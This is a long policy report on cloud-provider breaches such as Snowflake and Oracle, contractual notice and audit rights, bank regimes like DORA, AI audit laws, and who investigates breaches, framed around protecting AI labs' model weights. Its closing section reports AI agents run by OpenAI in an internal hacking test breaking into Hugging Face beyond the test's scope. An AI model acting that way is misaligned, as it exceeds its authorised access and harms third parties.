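Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated the thefts alongside Snowflake. Every case it worked on began with customer login details stolen by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. According to The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026), some of the passwords dated from November 2020 and still worked in 2024. The accounts had no second login factor and no network allow list, which would have limited logins to approved addresses. SecurityWeek reports that some of the infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities.

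The thieves had begun targeting Snowflake customers by 14 April 2024, TechTarget reported. That month Mandiant obtained stolen records that it later traced to one customer's Snowflake database, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Mandiant warned Snowflake in May, and the two companies told about 165 organisations that the thieves might have reached their data.

In August 2026 Connor Moucka pleaded guilty to computer fraud and other charges over the thefts. The U.S. Justice Department's press release, *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, says he and his partners compromised the data of at least 165 customers, but The Hacker News points out that 165 was originally the number of organisations warned. The release also quotes an official who puts the total at over 150, so it's best to treat 165 as approximate.

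The thieves collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms. These were some of the largest known victims:

| Snowflake customer | What the thieves took |
|---|---|
| AT&T | Call and text records, without the content, for nearly all its mobile customers from May to October 2022 |
| Ticketmaster | 560 million customer records, with contact and order details |
| Santander | Data on customers in Chile, Spain and Uruguay, and on staff |
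| Advance Auto Parts | Personal data on about 2.3 million people, including job applicants |

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that AT&T's records covered more than 100 million customers. The Ticketmaster figure in Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) is a number of records, so it may include the same person several times.

### Whose job was the second factor?

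In June 2024 Snowflake said it had found no evidence that a flaw, a misconfiguration or a breach of its platform had caused the thefts. According to BTW Media's *Snowflake's credential theft campaign and the limits of shared responsibility*, Snowflake's later annual report holds the company responsible for the security of the platform, while customers choose the controls for their own accounts. In that report, Snowflake attributes the thefts to customers who didn't meet obligations such as using a second factor.

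The evidence supports Snowflake's account of the cause. Mandiant was working with Snowflake, so its findings warrant some caution, but the court documents in Moucka's case also describe stolen login credentials. The Justice Department's headline describes him as hacking the provider, although the text below it describes him getting into customers' accounts.

Critics mostly accept this account of how the thieves got in, but argue that a company holding so much data should have required a second login factor and noticed the downloads. BTW Media argues that a customer's control over a setting shows who had to configure it, but not whether the provider's defaults, warnings and detection were good enough.

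A mass download is hard to detect because companies use Snowflake to move large amounts of data, and a huge transfer may be a routine report. But only Snowflake could see activity across all its customers and notice, for example, logins from unfamiliar addresses to accounts at dozens of unrelated companies. Mandiant based its May warning on stolen records that had surfaced elsewhere, which suggests that Snowflake's own monitoring hadn't flagged the thefts by then.

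The critics' case is stronger on the second factor. Snowflake's documentation at the time had each user enrol individually. Snowflake then tightened its rules in stages:

- In July 2024 it gave administrators a way to make the second factor compulsory for all their users.
- Since October 2024 it has required one by default for human users of new accounts.
- It scheduled a final phase for August to October 2026, after which a password alone would no longer open any remaining user's account, apart from trial and "reader" accounts.

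Snowflake also introduced stronger password rules and began automatically disabling leaked passwords, according to BTW Media. These changes show that Snowflake could enforce a second factor. The two-year schedule suggests it hadn't done so earlier because that would have broken the automated programs many customers run, which log in with a password. The changes may count for less in the lawsuits than one would expect, because US courts generally don't accept a later fix as proof of earlier negligence.

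### The lawsuits

In October 2024, a judicial panel sent the federal lawsuits over the thefts to one judge in Montana, Brian Morris. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, the plaintiffs allege that Snowflake and its customers failed to protect personal data and to notify people promptly. The panel expected Snowflake's security practices to be a particularly important issue because the plaintiffs claim that Snowflake and its customers share responsibility for the data.

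In October 2025 Morris let most of the contested claims continue. *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (Grande, 2025) reports that negligence claims survived against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and the lender LendingTree. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that claims by Los Angeles school families also survived, and that Snowflake largely failed to remove a group of financial institutions from the case.

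A negligence claim requires a duty of care, so Morris evidently thought the plaintiffs might be able to show that Snowflake owed them one. He hasn't found that it did, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true. A year earlier, another federal judge took a similar step in a case against Accellion, which made file-transfer software. He ruled that consumers had adequately alleged a "special relationship" with the company that carried their data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accellion Loses Bid to Toss Negligence Claim in Data Breach Suit* (2024).

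Snowflake's customers have paid much of the settlement money so far. Advance Auto Parts settled for $10 million and the retailer Neiman Marcus for $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). In December 2025, both groups of plaintiffs and Snowflake jointly asked Morris to permanently dismiss the claims against the company, and he agreed. A Texas judge gave final approval to AT&T's $177 million settlement in 2026, according to Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd*. Most of that money is for a different breach, and $28 million is for the records taken from Snowflake.

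The remaining cases are still active. In July 2026 Morris ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material about its own investigation of the breach and fined it $5,000 for "discovery abuses", according to Grande's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* (2026). An appeals court has since ruled that LendingTree can't force its customers into arbitration. Snowflake's shareholders have also sued, accusing the company in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) of a scheme to conceal "the lack of customer data security".

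No court appears to have decided whether Snowflake should have required a second factor. Even a ruling that it should have might not help an AI lab much. Most of the plaintiffs are people whose data was stolen, and several of Snowflake's customers are co-defendants. A lab that lost its weights would sue as a customer, so its contract would limit what it could claim.

### How the label moves the duty to notify

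Snowflake helped warn its customers even though it denied a breach of its platform. Standard cloud terms wouldn't necessarily have required it to. Under a clause that covers only the provider's own security, the notification deadline never starts if the weak point was the customer's password, even if the provider sees the theft happening.

Privacy law depends less on fault. Under the GDPR, a provider that sees a thief use a stolen password to copy personal data probably has to tell the customer, whatever the contract says, because the definition of a breach doesn't specify whose security failed. If the thief copies weights that contain no personal data, whether the provider has to tell the customer depends on the wording of the contract.

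A customer's duties to its own users are nearly the same whether the breach is considered its own or its provider's. In October 2025 the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Montana reported that an incident at Conduent, a company it used, might have exposed data on up to 462,000 members. Montana's state auditor opened an investigation into whether the insurer had reported it in time. The insurer says it heard from Conduent on 1 July and finished its own analysis on 23 September, according to KTVH's *Judge lets investigation into data breach affecting Blue Cross Blue Shield members*. The Montana State Auditor's Office claims in *Montana Court Backs Auditor James Brown’s Authority to Investigate Potential Violations* that the insurer knew in January. In April 2026 a judge allowed the investigation to continue without deciding who was right.

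The intrusion was at Conduent, but the insurer is having to defend the timing of its own disclosure. An AI lab could face the same problem with its users if its provider was slow to tell it about a breach. The lab would then need a dated copy of the provider's first notice to show when it knew.

### Oracle's denial in 2025

In March 2025 someone on a crime forum offered to sell about six million records, including encrypted passwords and key files, supposedly from Oracle Cloud's login servers. Oracle told reporters that Oracle Cloud had not been breached and that none of its customers had lost data. The security news site BleepingComputer then contacted companies named in samples of the records, and several confirmed that the names and email addresses were genuine.

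In early April, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had privately told some customers about a theft of old login details. Oracle then told its customers by email that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current service, hadn't suffered a breach. It said that a hacker had taken and published user names from "two obsolete servers" that had never been part of that service, and that the passwords on them were unusable because Oracle had encrypted or scrambled them.

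Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who counted Microsoft's notices in 2024, pointed out that Oracle had renamed its older cloud service "Oracle Classic". A denial about "Oracle Cloud" could therefore be literally true and still mislead a customer whose data was on the older service.

On 16 April, CISA described the scope of the incident as unconfirmed but advised organisations to reset the passwords of users they knew were affected, monitor login records for unusual activity, and require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. It also told them to search their code and scripts for embedded passwords, which are easy to overlook and can give an intruder long-term access.

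Oracle acknowledged in its email that an intruder got into two of its servers and took customers' user names. It's still unclear how recent the data was. Oracle told some customers that the system had been out of use for eight years, but Bloomberg's source said some of the login details dated from 2024. Oracle also has not published a technical report that would let outsiders check its claim about the passwords.

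The compromised machines were Oracle's, so the breach would ordinarily count as the provider's, but the dispute was about which product the machines belonged to. A lab could face the same problem if its contract promised notice only for breaches of one named service and its old checkpoints were on a retired one.

Another Oracle case that spring mixed the two kinds of intrusion. Someone used stolen customer credentials to get into old servers at Oracle's health records business and copied patient data. BleepingComputer reported that Oracle told hospitals it wouldn't notify patients for them, and that each hospital had to work out whether the law required notification.

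### An engineer's stolen key

Suppose an infostealer on an engineer's home computer copies the access key for a lab's checkpoint storage, and an intruder uses it to download the lab's best model. This is a common way in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) attributed 47.1% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2025 to weak or missing credentials, although the share fell later in the year. Most of the duties to give notice would fall on the lab:

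| Who would notify | Who would receive it | Is there a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Lab | No under AWS's published terms, and arguable under Microsoft's |
| Lab | Provider | Yes on Microsoft's cloud, where customers must report possible misuse of credentials |
| Lab | EU's AI Office | Probably, within five days, if the lab has signed the EU code of practice |
| Lab | Its users | Only if the intruder also reached their personal data |
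| Lab | Businesses whose fine-tunes were in the same storage | Depends on the lab's contracts with them |

The lab could also collect most of the evidence itself, if it had prepared. AWS's logging service doesn't record who reads individual files in S3 unless the customer turns that feature on and pays for it. Without those records, the lab might see changes to its storage settings but no downloads. The provider would still have its own network records, and it alone could check whether the same intruder had tried other customers' storage. The engineer's computer might contain traces of the malware, but neither company would have them unless the lab examined the machine.

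This dispute is hardest to resolve when the engineer's computer shows no sign of compromise. The lab might suspect a forged login, as in the Storm-0558 intrusion, while the provider insists that somebody used a valid credential. The lab's own log could look much the same in either case. Only the provider can check whether its identity system ever issued the login token, so it would be deciding whether it owed notice from records the lab couldn't read.

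In the Snowflake case, investigators had evidence from outside both companies, because many of the passwords had already appeared in infostealer collections. A lab can search those collections for its own credentials. Finding the engineer's key there would support the provider's account, but its absence would prove little, since thieves don't share everything they steal.

A lab could avoid much of this argument by negotiating a notice clause that applies regardless of fault. The provider would have to tell the lab whenever it learned that an unauthorised person had read the lab's files. Providers often can't tell a thief with the right password from an employee and would object on that ground, but the clause would cover only what they found out. The lab would also need the right to see which login tokens the provider had issued for its account, and the provider would have to keep those records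 for a minimum period.

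## Could bank-style audit rights work for AI developers?

An AI lab has to negotiate for the right to inspect its cloud provider, whereas a bank in the EU must have that right in its contract before it uses a provider for anything critical. Regulators in the EU, the UK and the US can also inspect some providers themselves. But regulators designed many of these rules with outages in mind, so the rules deal less well with a theft that goes unnoticed.

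### Why providers' own reports weren't enough

Bank regulators still accept assurance reports such as SOC 2, but European regulators no longer let a bank rely only on these reports year after year for a critical service. The European Banking Authority took this position in its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, and EU law now contains a similar rule. A bank that uses such reports must check that they cover the systems it depends on and that the auditor tested whether the controls work. The bank must also have the right to ask for a wider scope and to carry out its own audit.

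One reason is that the provider largely decides what the report covers. If the provider's auditor leaves out the system that stores signing keys, no bank can learn from the report about weaknesses in that system.

Regulators also worried about so many banks depending on the same few companies. HM Treasury (2024) quotes the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which concluded in 2021 that this reliance could increase risks to financial stability without "greater direct regulatory oversight" of the providers. A bank can estimate its own losses from an outage, but it has little reason to count the losses to everyone else if 50 banks stop taking payments at once.

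### What DORA requires in a contract

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. Article 30 lists the terms they must have in their contracts with technology suppliers. For a service that supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the main ones are:

- Audit: the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator get "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", as reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*. They can copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations, and no other contract term may get in the way.
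- Testing: the provider must cooperate when the bank hires people to imitate real attackers against its live systems.
- Warnings: the provider must tell the bank about any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service at the agreed level.
- Help during incidents: the provider must assist the bank at no extra cost or, as The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.30* puts it, at "a cost fixed in advance". This term applies to every technology contract.
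- Exit: the provider must keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. The Dutch markets regulator, AFM, tells firms that they must always have an exit strategy for critical outsourcing.

If an intruder copies a bank's files without slowing the service, the warning term doesn't clearly apply, because the provider can still deliver the service at the agreed level. The term on help fits better, since DORA counts a loss of confidentiality as an incident, but a bank can't ask for help with a theft it doesn't know about.

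A bank that hears a rumour of a break-in is in a much better position than a lab, though, because it can send in its own auditor without first showing that the provider's reports are inadequate. A lab on Microsoft's standard terms would have to show that first.

Suppliers may also try to charge for these terms. Someone asked ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, whether a supplier may bill a financial company "merely for signing" a DORA addendum. ESMA rejected the question without answering it.

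### Direct oversight in the EU and the UK

DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct EU oversight. The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities jointly designate "critical" providers and appoint one of themselves as Lead Overseer for each, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. They started from registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On 18 November 2025 they published their list of 19 critical providers.

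The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported five more on 17 November.

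| Type of company | EU, November 2025 | UK, July and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | AWS, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data centres | Digital Realty, Equinix | None |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange | None |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

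The lists cover the three biggest clouds, but not specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave.

An EU Lead Overseer can demand documents and inspect a provider's premises. If the provider doesn't cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. But after an inspection, the overseer can only make recommendations. If the provider ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

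Outsiders can't easily tell what the overseers have done since November 2025. A Lead Overseer sends its recommendations to the provider and the regulators, and has to name the provider publicly only if the provider doesn't respond or gives poor reasons for refusing. A lab that rents from the same provider might never hear that an overseer had found a weakness in the provider's login system.

In the UK, providers must keep in touch with regulators and client firms, particularly during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* says regulators can require providers to test disaster scenarios, assess themselves, undergo outside expert reviews, and report incidents in phases to regulators and affected firms. The regulators' definition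 of an incident includes serious harm to the confidentiality of a client firm's data or other assets. The UK regime is better than DORA's contract terms in this respect, because a theft can trigger a report to the customer even if it doesn't disrupt service.

The customer has to be a financial firm, though. The regulators oversee only the "systemic services provided to the financial sector", according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). If an intruder copied a bank's files and an AI lab's files from AWS storage in London, these rules might require AWS to report the theft to the bank but not to the lab. The lab may still benefit indirectly, because when a provider fixes a shared login system for its banks, its other customers get the fix too.

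### American examinations and the four-hour rule

In the US, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a federal banking regulator examine the work a supplier does for a bank as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Regulators can share the resulting reports with the supplier's client banks but otherwise keep them confidential.

Even a regulator may get only limited access. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon site in Virginia that April. An Amazon employee accompanied them, and they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but couldn't take anything away.

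In 2021, the OCC (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and two other banking regulators issued a separate final rule on notice. A bank must tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. Its service providers must tell the bank about some incidents "as soon as possible". The text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Bank service provider notification* limits this duty to incidents that the provider has determined have materially disrupted or degraded the bank's service for four or more hours, or are reasonably likely to.

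A computer failure that stops payments for five hours therefore requires notice, but the theft of a database doesn't if the service keeps running normally. Older guidance partly fills this gap by expecting banks to have contracts that require suppliers to report unauthorised access to customer information. That again protects personal data, so even if an American lab had the same rights as a bank under these rules, its supplier still wouldn't have to tell it about stolen weights.

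Labs could usefully copy the rule's default for whom to notify. If a bank hasn't given the provider a contact, the provider must notify the bank's chief executive and chief information officer, or two people with comparable responsibilities, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2021-55* (2021).

### How banks use their audit rights

Few banks could audit AWS by themselves, so many use pooled audits, in which several banks agree on the questions, send one team and share its findings. Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* lists pooled audits among the methods EU financial companies can use, alongside their own audits and audits by a firm they appoint.

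The best-known group is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a not-for-profit association of European financial institutions. AWS called the group's 2023 audit its fifth in five years and has since completed the 2024 audit. The group's 2020 audit of Google Cloud was entirely remote because of the pandemic, according to *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021). The Worshipful Company of Information Technologists, a City of London guild, announced its first pooled cloud audit for UK and global banks, which it ran with the accountants Grant Thornton (WCIT, 2025). The guild presented the audit as pioneering, but auditors quoted in IIA Netherlands' *Pooled audits on cloud service providers* (2020) had already done pooled audits at two providers in 2018 and 2019.

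For the 2024 audit of AWS, the team did fieldwork at one location in Europe and one in North America. It used the Cloud Controls Matrix, a standard list of security controls for cloud services, and covered data protection, incident response, access controls and the ability to keep running through a failure, according to AWS News' *AWS successfully completes CCAG 2024 pooled audit with European financial institutions* (2025). AWS calls the audit successful, but outsiders can't judge that without the findings.

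There doesn't seem to be a published price for a pooled audit, but sharing one would save money. If an audit cost €600,000 and 30 banks split the bill equally, each would pay €20,000. The provider would also host one team instead of 30.

A pooled audit improves on a SOC 2 report mainly because the customers choose the auditors and the questions. Banks worried about signing keys can ask how the provider stores them and when it last replaced one. But the auditors still examine how the controls normally work, about once a year and by appointment, so they are unlikely to find a particular theft.

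### What providers object to

Providers' most serious objection is that an audit could expose other customers' secrets. Under DORA, if an audit would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the provider can agree on another form of assurance, such as filtered records. The bank then has to trust the filtering, as under Microsoft's terms.

Audit rights sometimes conflict with other laws. In a question submitted to the EU's insurance authority in November 2024, someone wrote that Finnish law doesn't allow access to telecom operators' data, so suppliers of data connections can't agree to the access that DORA requires (EIOPA's *DORA 134*). The authority rejected the question, leaving the conflict unresolved.

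The other big objection is the number of audits. If 5,000 financial companies each audited the same provider once a year, the provider would have to start about 20 audits every working day. Every visitor with access to a data centre is also a small security risk. Pooled audits largely address both problems, and a provider can reasonably ask its customers to use them for routine checks. But they don't help a single customer that urgently needs to know whether someone took its files.

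Providers can be more flexible when banks ask for something together. In 2025 American banks and their trade associations jointly drew up recommendations, including that providers give financial customers evidence of their service tests and resilience exercises. They consulted AWS, Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft. Some providers accepted the recommendations publicly and others "quietly incorporated them into product offerings", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). This is the banks' own account, and the recommendations mostly concern reliability, but it suggests that customers can win some changes without a new law.

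### What a lab can't copy from a bank

A bank's best argument in a negotiation is that it can't legally sign without these terms. A provider that refused them would lose much of its business with European financial firms. No equivalent law stops a lab from storing its weights with a provider that won't allow inspections, so the provider can refuse and expect the lab to sign anyway.

A lab's size could partly make up for this. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a provider would not face thousands of audits from them, and it has reason to accept some inconvenience to keep a customer that pays billions of dollars a month for computing. The confidentiality objection is also weaker when a lab has a whole data centre to itself, although it still applies to shared login systems. But labs have been short of chips, so a lab that turns down a contract over an audit clause may have to delay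 its next model.

The provider may also own part of the lab. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A provider that has invested in a lab has a good reason to protect the weights, because it loses money if somebody steals the lab's best model. But it may be less keen on an audit that finds a weakness its other customers would want to know about, and the lab's managers might hesitate to press one of their biggest shareholders.

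Competition makes audits harder still, because Google wouldn't want a rival lab's engineers studying how it connects its chips or secures its own weights. An outside audit firm bound by confidentiality could address much of this concern. Competing banks already share auditors, and labs that use the same cloud could too, provided their lawyers kept them from exchanging commercial plans. A small lab would gain the most because it could never get such an audit alone.

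Bank rules may apply indirectly to some AI hosting. A lab that sells a model to a European bank becomes one of the bank's technology suppliers under DORA. If the model supports a critical function, the bank's access and inspection rights are supposed to extend to the lab's important subcontractors, which could include its cloud provider. The bank could then have a stronger right to inspect the machines than the lab that rents them. That right would cover only the service the bank uses, not a cluster where the lab trains its next model.

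The Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, said that as financial companies use more AI, the government may need to designate specific AI firms as critical third parties, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). A designated lab would have to answer regulators' questions about its own suppliers. It still wouldn't have a legal right to inspect its cloud host, but it could tell the host that a regulator wanted the information.

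### Would the new audits of AI developers reach their hosts?

Of three American measures from 2026 that deal with audits of AI companies, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit by law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement unique among the state laws on frontier models. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later.

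Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section on safety frameworks. Because a framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights, an auditor could reasonably ask where the weights are and how the developer knows they are safe there. The developer's duty to report incidents is in a different section, which the audit doesn't cover.

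The act doesn't mention cloud providers. Its closest provision requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff are in charge of how its "contractors" carry them out. A cloud provider is arguably a contractor, so the auditor could ask who at the developer supervises it. The auditor must also get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, but the act doesn't specify who must grant that access. The developer has the duty to arrange the audit, and nothing in the audit clause requires a cloud provider to give the auditor access to its facilities or logs. The auditor will therefore probably see only what the developer has about its cloud provider, which may be just a SOC 2 report.

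But if the lab had promised in its framework to use only hosts that allow inspections, the auditor would have to check whether the lab's contracts included a right to inspect.

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. A state agency must set up a public register of them by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors must also meet independence standards, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law doesn't require a lab to have an audit or a host to allow one. An early version, analysed by the California State Assembly in 2025, covered only audits that were required by another state law and assessed "an AI system or model". If the final definition is similar, an inspection of a data centre's access controls might not count as an AI audit. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026)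 sees the law as a first step towards audit requirements, so a later law could still include hosts.

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. They didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

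The accord wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) covers how a company's own models behave, including that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could stretch "cybersecurity" to include the theft of model weights, but the companies didn't commit to letting anyone inspect the machines they rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which host much of this work, didn't sign. Google signed as a developer, so its auditor could check how Gemini behaves without inspecting the Google machines that run Anthropic's Claude.

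## Who investigates a provider's breach independently?

Audits check how a provider normally works, so reconstructing a particular break-in takes a separate investigation, which the provider usually does itself or hires a firm to do. From 2022 until January 2025, the US also had a public body to investigate breaches, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which produced the fullest account of Storm-0558. The government dismissed the Board's members and doesn't appear to have replaced them. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The independent investigators came from two research groups that OpenAI had invited in.

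### A board that could only ask

In an executive order of May 2021, President Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, which started work in February 2022. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as an advisory body loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The NTSB has its own investigators and can compel people to hand over evidence, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board's members had other full-time jobs and companies could refuse to talk to them.

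The board's members came from government and industry. Total Telecom's *Senators push Homeland Security to reinstate Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that there were 20, including Chris Inglis, the National Cyber Director, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google.

Joyce (2024), who was a member of the Board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that it gathered input from 20 organisations, experts and affected companies for the Microsoft review. Microsoft cooperated, and had good reason to, because it sells so much software to the government. But it withheld its discussions about correcting its public explanation, on the grounds that they were legally privileged. A subpoena might not have changed that, since privilege usually protects such discussions from subpoenas too. The lack of a subpoena would matter more with a small AI cloud provider that had no federal contracts and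 could decline to take part.

In 2023, DHS asked Congress to make the Cyber Safety Review Board permanent and give it limited subpoena power. While Congress was considering the Board's design, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) suggested ways to make it more effective. Congress never passed the change DHS had requested.

### Rivals on the panel, and the case it skipped

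Critics objected that some members worked for competitors of the companies under review. Adkins, the Board's deputy chair, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud services and email. The Board responded by recusing members from reviews where they had a conflict. Dmitri Alperovitch served as acting deputy chair for the Microsoft report. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft's security products, but left in 2020. Recusal deals with the obvious conflicts, but in a small industry it can also remove the people who know most about running a large cloud.

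The other complaint was that the Board didn't investigate the SolarWinds hack, though Biden's order told it to start there. Its first report, in July 2022, was about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. Officials said that government and industry had already studied SolarWinds closely and that the Log4j flaw was more urgent. That was reasonable in early 2022, when companies were still finding the flaw in their systems. But the SolarWinds hackers had also forged login tokens to get into some victims' Microsoft cloud accounts. A review might have drawn attention to weaknesses in how Microsoft handled logins before Storm-0558 exploited a different one in 2023, though nobody can know whether Microsoft would have acted on it.

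### The dismissal and the attempts to bring it back

In January 2025, in the first week of the new Trump administration, DHS dismissed everyone on its advisory boards, including one on AI safety (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). The acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The dismissals included the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was reviewing break-ins at US telecoms companies by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China's government. It never published that review.

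Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) argues that Congress lost a source of information it needs for oversight and legislation. The Microsoft case supports this, because the House committee that questioned Microsoft's president in June 2024 worked from the CSRB's report.

People have tried several times since then to revive the Board or create a successor:

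- Four Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, asked DHS to re-establish it, according to Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), a press release of 30 May.
- In September 2025 Greene argued that the administration could keep the idea and improve on the original design.
- Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, described in ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.
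- DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on 18 November on what may be the same bill or a version of it.

Markey's board would have the subpoena power that the old board lacked. It would have to publish its findings and recommendations, but it could not regulate. It would look at major incidents, particularly those involving critical infrastructure, and at near misses, which companies and individuals could report anonymously. Near-miss reporting could suit cloud providers well, because a provider might admit to a stolen signing key that nobody had used yet if its name stayed out of the report.

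No such bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it.

### What happened to its recommendations

The Board also wanted CISA to validate the big cloud providers' security practices every year, whether or not there had been a major breach. CISA doesn't appear to have published any such validation. For an AI developer, an annual validation could have been more useful than another SOC 2 report, because a government agency would have chosen what to check and the provider wouldn't have paid for the work.

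The Board also wanted FedRAMP to be able to hold a special review of a certified service after an especially serious incident. Such a review would assess whether the government should still trust the service after, say, the theft of its signing key. The periodic reviews under FedRAMP's 2026 rule only test whether a provider follows the reporting procedures. There is no public sign that FedRAMP has held a special review.

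### Who can still investigate

Several other bodies can examine a provider's breach, but none of them does quite what the Board did.

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses and question an executive in public. But its staff rarely have the time or skills to search a provider's logs, so hearings tend to depend on technical work done by others. Committees also choose their subjects partly for political reasons.

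Each large federal agency has an inspector general, who can see the agency's records and subpoena documents from its contractors. Inspectors general investigate their own agency's programmes and usually can't compel outsiders to testify. In a typical case reported by ExecutiveGov, the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 identified AI uses lacked authorisation to operate. An inspector general could ask how a cloud breach affected the department's files, but would have no reason to look for a private lab's model weights.

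The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel documents and testimony. It mostly investigates in private and publishes when it brings or settles a case, which can take years. Blackbaud, which hosts software for charities, discovered a breach in May 2020 and told its customers that July. In February 2024, the FTC announced a case accusing the company of waiting nearly two months to notify customers and misinforming them about what the intruder had taken. The case shows that the FTC will act over bad breach notices, but it came too late to help customers decide what to do in 2020.

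The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, set up an incident review mechanism. ENISA reviews a significant or large-scale incident if the European Commission or the EU's network of national crisis managers asks it to. It can seek information from the companies involved but can't force them to provide it. The theft of one lab's checkpoint might not be large enough to qualify for review.

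Companies also hire security firms to investigate after a breach, as Snowflake hired Mandiant. These firms start within days and may see everything, but the client pays them and decides what to publish. Companies often hire them through lawyers, hoping the report will be privileged if somebody sues.

| Investigator | Access to evidence | Independence from the breached company | Publication | Speed |
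|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board, until January 2025 | Voluntary | High, with recusals for conflicts | Full public report | Nearly eight months for the Microsoft review |
| Congressional committee | Subpoenas for documents and witnesses | High, but open to party politics | Public hearings, sometimes a report | Weeks for a hearing, often a year or more for a report |
| Inspector general | Agency records, and subpoenas for contractors' documents | High | Usually public, without sensitive details | Months or years |
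| FTC | Can compel documents and testimony | High | Little until a case or settlement | Often years |
| EU review mechanism | Voluntary for companies | High | Report to EU and national authorities, with a public version possible | Starts only on request |
| Firm hired by the company | Whatever the company provides | Low | The company decides | Starts within days |

An AI lab that suspects its provider can complain to some of these bodies, but it can't make any of them investigate. The hired firm is the only one likely to examine the logs before the provider deletes them.

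### What Hugging Face told its users

Hugging Face runs a platform where companies and researchers store public and private AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI hadn't told them to attack anyone outside the test.

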